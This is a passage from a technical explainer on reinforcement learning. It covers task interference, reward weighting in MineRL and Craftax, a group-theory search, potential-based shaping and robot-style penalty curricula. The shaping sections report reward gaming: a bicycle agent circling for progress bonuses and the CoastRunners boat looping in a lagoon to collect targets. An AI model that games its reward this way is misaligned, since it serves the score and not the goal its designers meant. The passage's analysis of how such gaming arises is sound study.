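
Schaul and colleagues give both tasks equal weight. It takes only a small extension of their equations to find out what a larger weight would do. If training raises w1J1 + w2J2, the speed of task 1 becomes

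dJ1/dt = J1(1 − J1) × [2·w1·J1(1 − J1) − w2·J2(1 − J2)]

Task 1 therefore improves only if

2·w1·J1(1 − J1) > w2·J2(1 − J2)

With success rates of 1% and 30%, the hard task needs more than 0.21/(2 × 0.0099), or 10.6 times the weight of the easy one. The same calculation for other success rates gives these minimum ratios of w1 to w2:

| Hard task's success rate | Easy task at 30% | Easy task at 50% | Easy task at 99% |
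|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 10.6 | 12.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 105 | 125 | 5 |
| One in a million | 105,000 | 125,000 | 4,950 |

A ratio just above 10.6 is enough only for the first step, because the easy task's influence grows until that task reaches 50%. A ratio above 12.6 would keep the hard task improving until it passes 99%.

The ratio w1/w2 must also stay below an upper limit, here 42.4, because the easy task improves only if 2·w2·J2(1 − J2) is greater than w1·J1(1 − J1). Both tasks improve at the start when the ratio is between 10.6 and 42.4. The upper end of this range is always four times the lower end, but the range shifts as the success rates change, so a fixed ratio may not stay inside it.

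With a ratio of 15, for example, the hard task reaches 50% by about t = 7. The easy task first climbs from 30% to about 65%, then drops to about 10% as the hard one takes over the shared bias, and then recovers. Both are above 50% by about t = 22, compared with t = 3,500 at equal weights. Part of this gain comes from the larger total weight, which acts like a larger step size. When the weights are scaled down to add up to 2, as in the original problem, both tasks are above 50% by about t = 180, which is still about 20 times faster than with equal weights.

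Weighting the reward works much less well when success is very rare. With sampled actions and a step size of 0.1, one success with a weight of 105,000 would raise the bias toward action 1 by about 10,500. The policy would then choose action 1 in both contexts and almost never earn the easy task's reward again. A much smaller step size would prevent this but slow down the rest of the learning.

The formula also has to change for GRPO. If each context forms its own group, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so the trainer would have to apply the weight after the division or sample the hard task more often. Bay and Yearick found that updates in very large groups scale with √(J(1 − J)), which lowers the required ratio from 10.6 to about 2.3.

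### Evidence from larger systems

In the two-context example, the policy doesn't influence which context comes next. When it does, on-policy training can cause a plateau even without shared parameters. *A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2002) gives an example with two states, where staying in the first gives a reward of 1 per step, staying in the second gives 2, and moving between them gives nothing. The policy initially spends 80% of its time in the first state, so it learns to stay there faster than it learns to stay in the second. This reduces its visits to the second state, which slows learning there further. Even with exact gradients and twice the reward for staying in the second state, the average reward stays near 1 for a very long time, and the share of time spent in the second state falls to about one in ten million before the policy learns to stay there.

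Schaul and colleagues suggested that video games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose rooms require different skills, might suffer from ray interference. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues tested part of this idea in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020). Their agent stopped improving in that game at a score of about 6,600. They made a copy with its own parameters, started it where the first agent had got stuck, and trained it only on what came next. The copy scored up to 14,500. Neither training the original agent for longer nor doubling its network's capacity raised its score past the plateau, although its stored experience already included play beyond that point.

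Across the full set of Atari games, the separate copy improved the median score by 25%, compared with 3.3% from twice the training and 7.4% from twice the training with a larger network. Fedus and colleagues also measured how training on one part of a game changed the agent's prediction errors in other parts. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the errors rose in all the other parts they examined, while in *Pong* they generally fell. These results are good evidence for interference within a single game. They are weaker evidence for the other half of ray interference, because these agents learn to predict future rewards and train off-policy on stored experience.

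A network can also share a harmful direction across many problems. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) trained a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, by rewarding it for agreeing with its own majority answer. Training on many problems could push it toward the same answer for all of them. Changing the output layer to remove the shared direction prevented this, and restoring the direction brought the effect back. The reward did not depend on correctness, so the experiment supports the role of shared parameters but doesn't test whether a larger reward would help.

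Tasks may interfere much less in language models trained on correct answers than in the toy policy. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and coding. The parameter changes from reinforcement learning had an average cosine similarity of about 10⁻⁵ between tasks, compared with −1/2 for the gradients in the toy policy. Training on mathematics alone raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%, and the only decline on an untrained task was 0.4 percentage points.

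These results make strong conflict between the four subjects unlikely, but they compare the total changes from separate runs, not the gradients of two tasks at the same moment. They also don't rule out conflict between easy and hard problems within one subject, and *POPE* (2026) attributes stalled progress on hard problems in language model training to ray interference. Sharing a network can also help learning. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory that easier problems help a model learn slightly harder ones, with long plateaus only where the steps in difficulty are large.

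The weighted condition can be written for any two tasks. If ρ is the cosine between their gradients, task 1 improves only if

w1 × (length of ∇J1) > −ρ × w2 × (length of ∇J2)

If ρ is zero or positive, the second task does not lower the hard task's success rate, so the hard task needs no extra weight to prevent a decline. If ρ is negative, the required weight depends on the lengths of the gradients, which follow directly from the success rates only in the toy policy. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) measured these lengths in language models. In a mixture of three mathematics tasks, the squared gradient length for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times that of the others, so its gradient was up to about 5.7 times as long. Yet arithmetic improved least in the second half of training.

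Neither training reward nor the size of the advantages nor the length of the answers explained the differences between tasks. Wu and colleagues also tried sampling tasks with larger gradients more often, but this brought no consistent benefit and in several cases lowered average accuracy. A designer using the condition on a language model would therefore have to measure the gradients and the cosine between them, and measure again as training changes them.

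Schaul and colleagues note that many deep reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus, even on complex problems. They suggest that common techniques introduced for other reasons may reduce the effect. The tasks may also not conflict, or the benefits of sharing a network may outweigh the conflict. Total performance can improve smoothly even when the network learns tasks one after another, so they recommend tracking each task separately where possible.

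### Reducing the conflict or changing the data

If progress on one task stalls and later resumes, and other tasks improve during the stall, Schaul and colleagues suggest training a separate network for each task on the same fixed data. If only the total reward is available, a researcher can look for plateaus in individual runs, since averaging many runs tends to hide them. Plateaus that disappear with a different network or less on-policy data are probably due to ray interference.

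Some methods reduce interference by giving the network separate output layers or modules for different tasks, or by removing the conflicting part of the gradients. A trainer can also train a separate network on each task and then train a single network to imitate them all. These methods generally require knowing what the tasks are. When one reward combines the tasks without identifying them, Schaul and colleagues suggest training a diverse population of policies, since different members may learn different skills.

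Other remedies make the training data depend less on current performance. If 10% of the actions in the two-action example are random, the policy tries the right action at least 5% of the time. The factor J becomes 0.9J + 0.05, and the required weight for tasks at 1% and 30% falls from 10.6 to about 1.9. This works only if the trainer doesn't correct the updates for the random choices, because an exact correction would restore the factor J. With 1,000 possible actions and the same 10% rate, random choices would land on the right one only 0.01% of the time. Schaul and colleagues also mention reward shaping, which gives a failing policy intermediate rewards to learn from, and replaying stored experience in a more balanced mixture.

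They also consider the natural policy gradient a plausible remedy. In Kakade's example, it reached the best policy about ten million times faster than the ordinary gradient. That result used exact gradients, but Mei and colleagues proved that the natural gradient can settle permanently on an inferior action when actions are sampled.

Schaul and colleagues warn that a curriculum that chooses tasks by recent learning progress can make ray interference worse. Drawing a task more often has the same average effect as giving it more weight. In the example, the hard task declines while the easy task improves, so such a curriculum would favour the easy task. If it drew the easy task nine times as often as the hard one, the hard task would need more than 95 times the easy task's reward weight to improve, instead of 10.6 times.

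## Large rewards for rare successes in Minecraft, Craftax and a mathematical search

In the two-task example, a moderately larger weight helped a hard task with a 1% success rate, but weighting worked much less well when the success rate was one in a million. Designers of larger tasks often put their biggest rewards on successes about as rare as one in a million. Such a reward has an effect only if the agent (a policy acting in a game or other environment) earns it during training and then learns to earn it again.

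### The diamond task in Minecraft

In the video game Minecraft, a player collects materials from a world made of blocks and turns them into tools. MineRL, a series of competitions that began in 2019, asked agents to find a diamond within 18,000 steps, or 15 minutes of play. Because the task, called ObtainDiamond, was so difficult, the organisers also rewarded the items that an agent needs along the way, as they explained in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019). An agent earned each reward once per rollout. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) used the same scale:

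| Item | Reward | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

The diamond makes up 65% of the maximum total reward, and an agent needs the easier items to reach it. For example, *SEIHAI* (2021), a description of one competition entry, points out that an agent cannot mine stone without a wooden pickaxe. A policy that reliably finds diamonds also collects the other rewards, so the weighted objective gives an agent little reason to stop at an easier item.

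Doubling the reward at each stage keeps each item's contribution to the expected reward about the same only if about half of the rollouts that reach one item go on to reach the next. If only one in ten goes on, each item contributes about a fifth as much as the one before. At that rate, one in 100 billion rollouts that collect a log would go on to collect a diamond, and the diamond's 1,024 points would add about 0.00000001 to the expected reward.

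*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that no entrant obtained a diamond, even though entrants could also train their agents on recordings of human players. In 2021, participants obtained one in an introductory track that allowed any technique, according to *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022). *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) notes that by the following year, one of OpenAI's VPT models, which first learned from videos of human play, obtained diamonds in 20% of its attempts. The main obstacle in the early competitions was therefore probably reaching a diamond at all. Human examples can bring an agent much closer to one before reinforcement learning starts.

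DreamerV3 was the first system to collect diamonds when learning from scratch, without human examples, and it did so without rising rewards. The work first appeared as *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), and *Nature* published a revised version in 2025. Each of the twelve items earned 1 point, so the diamond made up about 8% of the maximum total, compared with 65% under the rising rewards. DreamerV3 found diamonds in only a small share of its rollouts.

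This was not a controlled test of the weights, because several other things differed too. DreamerV3 trained for 100 million steps, while the competition allowed 8 million. Its developers made blocks break faster, since a policy that samples its actions at random rarely holds down the same button long enough to break a hard block. DreamerV3 also learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and trains its policy on imagined rollouts. It trains this model on stored experience, so one rare success can contribute to many later updates. The result shows that an agent can learn to find diamonds without a larger reward for them, but not whether DreamerV3 would have done better or worse with the competition's rewards.

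### Craftax and its four levels of reward

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a faster two-dimensional game that combines Minecraft-style crafting with dungeon exploration. The player starts above ground and can go down through eight more floors with increasingly dangerous enemies. The game rewards each achievement the first time it happens in a rollout. It also subtracts 0.1 for each point of health lost to damage and adds 0.1 for each point recovered.

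| Level | Achievements | Reward for each | Share of maximum | First agents, after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 25 | 1 | 11% | Learned most |
| Intermediate | 18 | 3 | 24% | Learned some |
| Advanced | 15 | 5 | 33% | Reached none |
| Very advanced | 9 | 8 | 32% | Reached none |

The two upper levels account for 147 of the 226 available points, and the first agents earned none of those 147. Matthews and colleagues tested PPO with and without memory, and with three exploration bonuses. Memory helped, but none of the bonuses raised the total reward, and one lowered it considerably. The agent with memory barely improved its score when trained for ten times as long.

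The size of the rewards does seem to have mattered at the entrance to the dungeon. In early experiments, each achievement earned 1 point. Agents that went down usually died quickly and learned to stay away, so the designers introduced the higher rewards. To see why this could help, suppose an agent expects to earn 2 more points if it stays above ground but will die soon after going down. Staying above ground is better if entering the dungeon earns 1 point, but going down is better if it earns 3.

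These agents had already encountered the dungeon, so the problem was what they learned from it. Avoiding it made sense at their level of skill. But more than half of the achievements require going underground, so a skilled agent would earn more by descending even if every achievement gave the same reward. The larger reward may have kept agents in the dungeon long enough to practise. However, Matthews and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, and no published study appears to have varied the Craftax rewards while keeping the agent the same.

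Matthews and colleagues also saw the success rate for an easy achievement, defeating a zombie, fall during training. This achievement earns 1 point, and zombies live only above ground. The decline was largest for the strongest agent, which was spending more time in the dungeon. The researchers explain the decline as agents giving up low rewards above ground for higher ones below. If so, the strongest agent was following its weighted objective.

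In the simpler Craftax-Classic, every achievement earns 1 point. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examined a PPO agent trained on this game for 10 billion steps. The agent obtained almost every achievement in each rollout, but it still struggled to eat a plant it had grown and to collect a diamond (35.0% of rollouts). Both come at the end of a long sequence of other achievements. Reward size cannot explain why the agent obtained these two less often, since all achievements earn the same.

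Most of the agents in *SCALAR* (2026) entered the dungeon in 80% to 95% of rollouts in full Craftax, whereas the same methods collected a diamond in only 35% to 40% of rollouts in Craftax-Classic. Entering the dungeon gives three times the reward of collecting a diamond, but *SCALAR* attributes the difference in success rates to the maps. The area above ground is smaller in full Craftax, so an agent wandering at random often finds the stairs before it dies.

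### Practice on the deeper floors

Progress since 2024 has been modest. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reported that the best agent at the time earned 18% of the maximum reward. One of the highest results since then is DiCode's average of 48.55 points, or 21% of the maximum. DiCode, presented in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), uses a language model to write practice levels for the agent, some of which start the agent underground with tools.

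In *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the language model with fixed rules. Their system stores agents' progress during training, such as the floor they reached and the tools they had, and uses it to create starting points for later practice. After about 2 billion steps, it averaged 46.70 points in the normal game, compared with 41.91 for PPO with the same network and no curriculum.

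Intermediate achievements accounted for 3.6 points of the 4.8-point difference, basic ones for 1.1, and advanced ones for less than 0.1. No agent in the comparison earned a very advanced achievement in testing, so they may never have encountered those rewards in training either.

Ordinary training stops making progress at the Gnomish Mines, the second floor below ground. An agent has to kill eight orcs on the floor above to enter. Agents trained with ordinary PPO entered the mines in 5.4% of test rollouts (1,668 of 30,720) but never earned the 3 points for defeating a gnome warrior. Agents trained with the curriculum entered in 26% of rollouts and defeated a warrior in 20%.

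Runs with the same rewards and curriculum gave very different results. Halfway through training, two of the three main runs defeated a warrior in about 1% of the rollouts that entered the mines, while the third did so in 68.5%. By the end, the rate was between 74.9% and 79.0% in all three. In a variant that did not pass on stored progress, one run defeated no warriors in 3,274 visits to the mines, and another succeeded in 2,250 of 2,801. A long period with almost no success, followed by a large rise, suggests that the main difficulty was getting the first successes, and that the skill developed quickly once agents had enough of them to learn from.

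A separate experiment tested access to practice more directly. A language model wrote the practice tasks, and a filter rejected tasks that started the agent on a floor it had not yet earned the right to enter. Zhu and colleagues removed only that rule from the filter. In the pair of runs they examined in detail, the share of warrior tasks that started in the mines or deeper rose from 0 of 25 to 32 of 33. All three runs without the rule exceeded the researchers' thresholds for four skills: entering the mines, defeating warriors, defeating archers, and eating bats. None of the three runs with the rule did.

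The total score would have been a poor guide to these skills. Averaged over late training, agents defeated a warrior in 15.1% of rollouts with none of the filter's restrictions and 1.6% with all of them, but their average totals were almost identical, at 43.9 and 44.0 points. Defeating a warrior earns 3 points, so a difference of 13.5 percentage points changes the average total by only 0.4.

The main comparison with ordinary PPO is harder to interpret because the curriculum changes the rewards as well as the starting points, adding a reward of 20 when an agent completes a practice task. Removing the stored progress, or keeping the difficulty of each task fixed, hardly changed the average score. Zhu and colleagues show that the whole system works better than ordinary training, but they don't show which part is responsible.

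More success in training does not always carry over to the normal game. In one experiment by Matthews and colleagues, a method that swapped blocks around in the training worlds raised the share of rollouts with a diamond from 7% in ordinary worlds to more than 30% in the altered ones. But in tests on ordinary worlds, it performed worst of all the methods they compared.

### A mathematical search with a reward of 1,000

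*What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning* (Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues, 2024; published at NeurIPS in 2025) studies a search in which only a complete solution earns a large reward. The search comes from the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, an open problem in group theory, the study of operations that can be combined and undone.

Each problem consists of two words made from the letters x and y and their inverses, x⁻¹ and y⁻¹. A letter next to its inverse cancels out. The goal is to reduce one word to x or x⁻¹ and the other to y or y⁻¹. The agent has 12 possible moves, which either attach one word or its inverse to the end of the other, or put a letter at one end of a word and its inverse at the other end. For example, the pair (xy, y) can be solved in one move by attaching y⁻¹ to the first word, which gives xyy⁻¹ and reduces to x.

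The conjecture is that such a solution exists for every pair that describes the trivial group, which has only one element. In hard problems, the words may first have to grow much longer. Mathematicians have proved that, for some families of solvable pairs, the number of moves needed grows faster than exponentially with the length of the words.

The agent earned 1,000 points for a solution. For every other move, it lost one point for each letter left in the two words, up to 10. The penalty was the same for all pairs with ten or more letters, so the agent couldn't tell from it which moves made such a pair easier to solve.

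The reward favoured solving the problem, so when the agent failed to find a solution, it was not because an easier outcome scored higher. With a limit of 200 moves, an attempt that stays above ten letters and fails loses 2,000 points, while one that solves the problem on the last move loses 990, before any discount for later rewards.

Shehper and colleagues tested 1,190 problems from a well-known family of possible counterexamples to the conjecture. A greedy search, which always continues from the shortest pair found so far, solved 533 of them within a million steps. The best PPO agent with a limit of 200 moves solved 431, all of which the greedy search also solved.

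Raising the limit to 400 moves reduced the number solved to 402. With a limit of 2,000 it fell to 219, although that run was still improving when it ended. A longer limit allows longer solutions but makes it harder to work out which moves led to success. Shehper and colleagues then raised the limit gradually from 200 to 1,200 during training. The best agent trained this way solved two problems that the greedy search had not. After the researchers removed unnecessary moves, the solutions took 195 and 381 moves.

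A policy that chose uniformly at random among the 12 moves would produce that exact 195-move sequence about once in 10²¹⁰ attempts. Other solutions may exist, but the agent probably succeeded because it had learned from easier problems first.

Once an agent had solved a problem, it could often improve its solution. The first agents found shorter solutions than the greedy search for many problems, but longer ones for many others. Finding a first solution was harder, even though the agent spent three quarters of its training attempts on problems it had not yet solved.

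### Too few problems of medium difficulty

Shehper and colleagues conclude that an agent has little hope of solving a very rare case in isolation. They argue that hard problems usually belong to a family with many easier members, and that an agent should use the easier ones to prepare for the hard ones. They also propose combining sequences of moves that are often useful into single moves, which shortens long solutions. Their first attempts at this helped only modestly.

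Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues' follow-up, *The Two-Hump Problem* (2026), found that most problems in the family they had tested were either fairly easy or out of reach, with few of medium difficulty for an agent to learn from. An improved greedy search with larger moves solved 604 of the same 1,190 problems within 10,000 steps. Raising the limit to 1 million steps solved only 36 more, and raising it to 10 million solved no others, which left 550 unsolved.

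Applying random moves to a solved pair produced new problems, but these did not fill this gap because the results were easy to reverse. Fagan and colleagues instead worked through a much larger set of pairs and collected 125,192 solvable problems with short words. They also trained a second network to turn easy problems into harder ones that were still solvable.

They kept the reward for a solution at 1,000. With the larger moves and a network designed for the task, PPO solved 588 problems on average, compared with 457 for an earlier agent. Adding the new collection of solvable problems raised the average to 607. Leaving the 550 unsolved problems out of training also helped, since no agent ever earned a reward on them.

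The best agents solved 610 problems, all of them among the 640 that the greedy search had solved. The other 30 also have solutions, which the agents failed to learn to find. Nobody knows whether there is a reward to find in the 550 problems that no method has solved. If the conjecture is false, some of them may have no solution.

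## Intermediate rewards in a bicycle simulator, a boat race and robot control

The MineRL organisers rewarded each item on the way to a diamond only once per rollout. If an agent can collect an intermediate reward repeatedly, doing so may earn it more reward than reaching the goal. Adding intermediate rewards, called reward shaping, can help an agent reach a hard goal, but it can also lead the agent to pursue those rewards instead.

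In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a target 1,000 metres away. The agent had to learn to balance and steer at the same time, using a separate neural network for each. Their algorithm, Sarsa(λ), estimates how much future reward each action will bring. When a reward arrives, it also updates the estimates for the actions that came shortly before.

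An agent that keeps falling over will hardly ever reach a distant target, so it learns very little from a reward given only there. The earlier example of 20 even choices in a row shows how much intermediate rewards can help. If only a fully correct sequence earns a point, the exact gradient for each choice's logit is 1/2²⁰ × 1/2, or about 0.0000005. If every correct choice earns a point regardless of the others, the gradient is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, more than 500,000 times as large.

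Randløv and Alstrøm's first reward scheme rewarded the agent for driving toward the target but did not penalise it for driving away. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their account that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the scheme gave one point for each metre gained, each lap would earn 40 to 100 points, because the agent would get that many metres closer on one side of the circle and lose no points for riding back on the other. After 10 to 25 laps, it would have earned as much as by riding straight to the target.

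About twenty years later, researchers used newer algorithms to train a single agent to balance the bicycle and steer it to a target without shaping. How much shaping an agent needs to learn a hard goal therefore depends partly on the learning algorithm.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players normally try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

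The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. According to OpenAI, it could not have scored as high by completing the course normally.

The agent was therefore right to prefer the lagoon, given its reward. More practice at racing would not have changed this, because racing earned less reward. DeepMind (2020) classifies the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy.

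A large enough reward for finishing could have made a typical human race worth more than circling until time runs out. If human players average 100 points and the agent averages 120, the reward would have to be more than 20 points. But an agent might then score even higher by circling for most of the race and finishing at the last moment.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Shaping can avoid this problem if the agent loses the bonus when it goes back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this. A designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a score, such as how close the bicycle is to the target. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

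F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Any policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

Take three places, A, B and C, which form a loop. From C, the agent can either return to A or enter the goal, which pays 100 and ends the rollout. Every other move costs 1 point. One designer adds 3 points for each move toward C and ignores the move back. Another uses the potentials Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(C) = 6. Without discounting (γ = 1), the rewards are:

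| Move | Cost | Bonus for progress only | Bonus from the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| B to C | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| C to A | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| Whole lap | −3 | 6 | 0 |

With the first bonus, each lap brings a net gain of 3 points, so an agent with unlimited time does best by circling forever. With the second, each lap loses 3 points, the same as without shaping.

The bonuses also cancel with discounting. At γ = 0.9, the three bonuses from the potential are 2.7, 2.4 and −6. Discounted to the start of the lap, they add up to 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0. More generally, each state's potential enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so after T moves from a state s₀ to a state s_T, the total bonus is

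γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1, the first term shrinks toward 0 over a long rollout. For rollouts that end, the designer can set the final potential to 0. That leaves only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀.

With the progress-only bonus, a designer can make going straight to the goal better than circling by setting a large enough goal reward, but the size needed depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, circling forever from A is worth about 101 points and going straight to the goal about 102. Circling becomes better if the goal reward is less than 99. At γ = 0.999, this threshold rises to about 999 because the agent gives more weight to future laps.

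*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the problem, any added reward that lacks the potential form may make a suboptimal policy look best. Other forms can still work in specific problems. For example, milestone rewards in Minecraft don't have the potential form, since the agent keeps them even if it never finds a diamond, but they are compatible with the goal because a diamond requires the earlier items.

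### What potential-based shaping can speed up

Let Q(s, a) be the expected total future reward after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. As Klassen notes, potential-based shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for every policy. Because Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, shaping doesn't change how they rank by Q. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

The same formula implies that this shaping leaves the exact policy gradient unchanged. The gradient depends on each action's advantage, which is the action's value minus the policy's average value in that state, and shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from both values. Potential-based shaping therefore couldn't shorten the long plateaus in the earlier examples with exact gradients. It also has no effect when a trainer scores whole rollouts against each other, as GRPO does, if the rollouts start in the same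 state, end at potential 0 and aren't discounted. Shaping then adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each rollout's total, and the trainer removes it by subtracting the group's average.

Shaping of this kind can help methods that learn estimates of future reward, such as Sarsa(λ). Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with the potential added to its estimates. The potential acts as an initial guess about which states are valuable, so the learner's estimates can distinguish a promising direction from a poor one before it has reached the goal.

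A good guess makes learning easy. In a corridor where every step earns −1, let the potential be minus the number of steps left to the goal. A step toward the goal earns −1 + 1 = 0 and a step away earns −1 − 1 = −2, so the immediate reward is enough to identify the better direction. If the designer reverses the sign of the potential, a step toward the goal earns −2 and a step away earns 0. Going to the goal is still optimal, because the differences in potential cancel over the whole route, but the learner starts with a misleading guess it must correct. The theorem covers both potentials, so it doesn't guarantee how fast the agent learns.

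Designers can often estimate a useful potential. In one test problem Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, and each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An attempted step toward the goal therefore gains about 0.8 of a square on average, so the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a version where the agent had to collect flags in order, the potential depended on how many it had collected.

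### Robots that learn the task before the penalties

In robot control, the easily earned reward often comes from avoiding a penalty. Engineers penalise large movements because they want a robot to complete its task with small, smooth ones, but the robot can avoid the penalty completely by standing still.

Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, tested a remedy at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They split the reward into a base part for the task and an auxiliary part for the style of movement:

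r = r_base + w × r_aux

The agent first trains on the base part of the reward alone, then switches to the full reward once its policy fits its own estimates of future reward well enough. The researchers added this curriculum to SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) and TD3 (Twin-Delayed DDPG), two algorithms that learn from stored experience. The modified algorithms store the two parts of the reward separately, so they can rescore old experience with the full reward after the switch.

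They compared the curriculum with training on the full reward throughout, using four runs for each setting. The 15 simulated control tasks paid up to 1 point per step for the task, and the auxiliary part subtracted the size of every action. Average total rewards with w = 0.5 include these:

| Task and algorithm | Full reward throughout | Task first |
|---|---|---|
| Finger spin, SAC | −118 | 545 |
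| Finger spin, TD3 | −80 | 501 |
| Walker run, SAC | −15 | 165 |
| Walker stand, SAC | 785 | 777 |
| Fish swim, SAC | −26 | −314 |
| Reacher hard, TD3 | −857 | −823 |

In finger spin, a robot finger has to keep an object spinning. TD3 adds random noise to its actions during training, and on the finger's two motors this noise alone lowers the score by about 80 points per rollout. The ordinary TD3 agent scored −80, which suggests that it had learned to keep still. Training with the curriculum produced a policy that scored 501 under the same weights, so keeping still was not the best behaviour under this objective, and the ordinary agent had failed to learn a better one.

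This is still true when the penalty weight doubles. The SAC agent that trained with the curriculum at w = 1 scored 630 when evaluated at w = 0.5. A rollout can earn at most 1,000 points for the task, so the penalties at w = 0.5 subtracted at most 370. At w = 1, the same behavior would score at least 260, whereas a motionless finger can't score above 0.

The curriculum made little difference where the penalty didn't obstruct the task. For example, an agent balancing a pole on a cart does better with small movements anyway. The curriculum also couldn't help when the task was too hard, as in reacher hard with TD3, where both versions failed. In fish swim, no SAC run met the condition for switching, so those agents never trained on the penalty. This may explain their lower average, although the results varied widely between runs. Freitag and colleagues also cite a study of truck driving that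 found reward curricula largely ineffective.

They then tested a simulated mobile robot that had to reach a goal while keeping to a reference speed and path and moving smoothly. They varied the auxiliary weight from 0 to 1. The curriculum helped more as the weight grew, and with SAC the success rate stayed high at every weight. In a separate test with TD3, they added each of the three style rewards in turn to the rewards for the goal and for progress. None helped the robot learn to reach the goal, and they generally made it harder.

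The robot's progress reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ measures its position along the path. Training used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, but this reward leaves it out, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The omission adds 1% of the potential Φ to the reward at every step. In the three-place loop, endless circling would then earn about 3 bonus points instead of none, before subtracting the penalty for moves. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, so the omission probably mattered little here.

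### When learning the task first is not enough

A follow-up study varied the weights on robot-arm tasks such as picking up a cube or pulling it closer with a tool. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, used the formula

r = (1 − w) × r_base + w × r_aux

so that raising w also reduces the reward for the task. At w = 0.25, the task reward has three times the weight of the penalties, and at w = 0.75 the penalties have three times the weight of the task. The new curriculum starts at w = 0, waits until the task reward stops improving, and then raises w gradually to its target.

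At w = 0.25, agents trained on the full reward from the start succeeded in 62.1% of attempts on average, compared with 97.6% for agents trained with the curriculum. At w = 0.75, both groups ended near 0%. The first phase of the curriculum doesn't depend on the target weight, so the curriculum agents had presumably learned the tasks at both weights, but at w = 0.75 they stopped doing them when the penalties became large. This means the agents without the curriculum did worse at w = 0.25 mainly because they had trouble learning, while at w = 0.75 the objective itself probably favoured giving up the task. The change of reward could also have disrupted training, so confirming this would require comparing the weighted totals of a successful policy and a motionless one at w = 0.75.

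The gain at w = 0.25 also varied by task. In the task with the tool, the curriculum raised SAC's average reward from 0.00 to 0.29. For picking up a cube, SAC did about as well without the curriculum (0.33) as with it (0.32) under the same weights.

The exact moment of the switch mattered less than giving the agent enough time to learn the task first. On five tasks with SAC, switching after 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps worked about as well as the automatic rules. Switching after 250,000 steps gave worse results, though still clearly better than using the full reward from the start.

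Freitag and colleagues found a clearer case of a badly weighted objective with the mobile robot. They first put the 10-point reward for reaching the goal in the base part, so at w = 0.5 it fell to 5 points in the second phase. SAC with the curriculum had trouble learning the task, and the researchers concluded that a policy could score better by pursuing only the style rewards. At that weight, the style rewards could add up to 0.75 points per step, so seven steps of perfect driving were worth more than the goal. Reaching the goal also ended the rollout, which could otherwise last 300 steps.

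They therefore kept the goal reward at 10 points whatever the weight. This made the goal worth about 13 steps of perfect driving instead of 7, and the robot learned the task better. The robot still had some incentive to take longer. Ordinary TD3 succeeded no more often than TD3 with the curriculum, but it earned a slightly higher average reward, largely because it made smaller movements and took somewhat longer over each rollout.

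## Format and correctness in tool-use training

In the robot experiments, researchers chose the weight of each part of the reward. When a designer trains with GRPO on a sum of several rewards, the influence of each also depends on its numerical range and on how much it varies between rollouts. A designer who simply adds two scores may therefore give one far less influence than intended.

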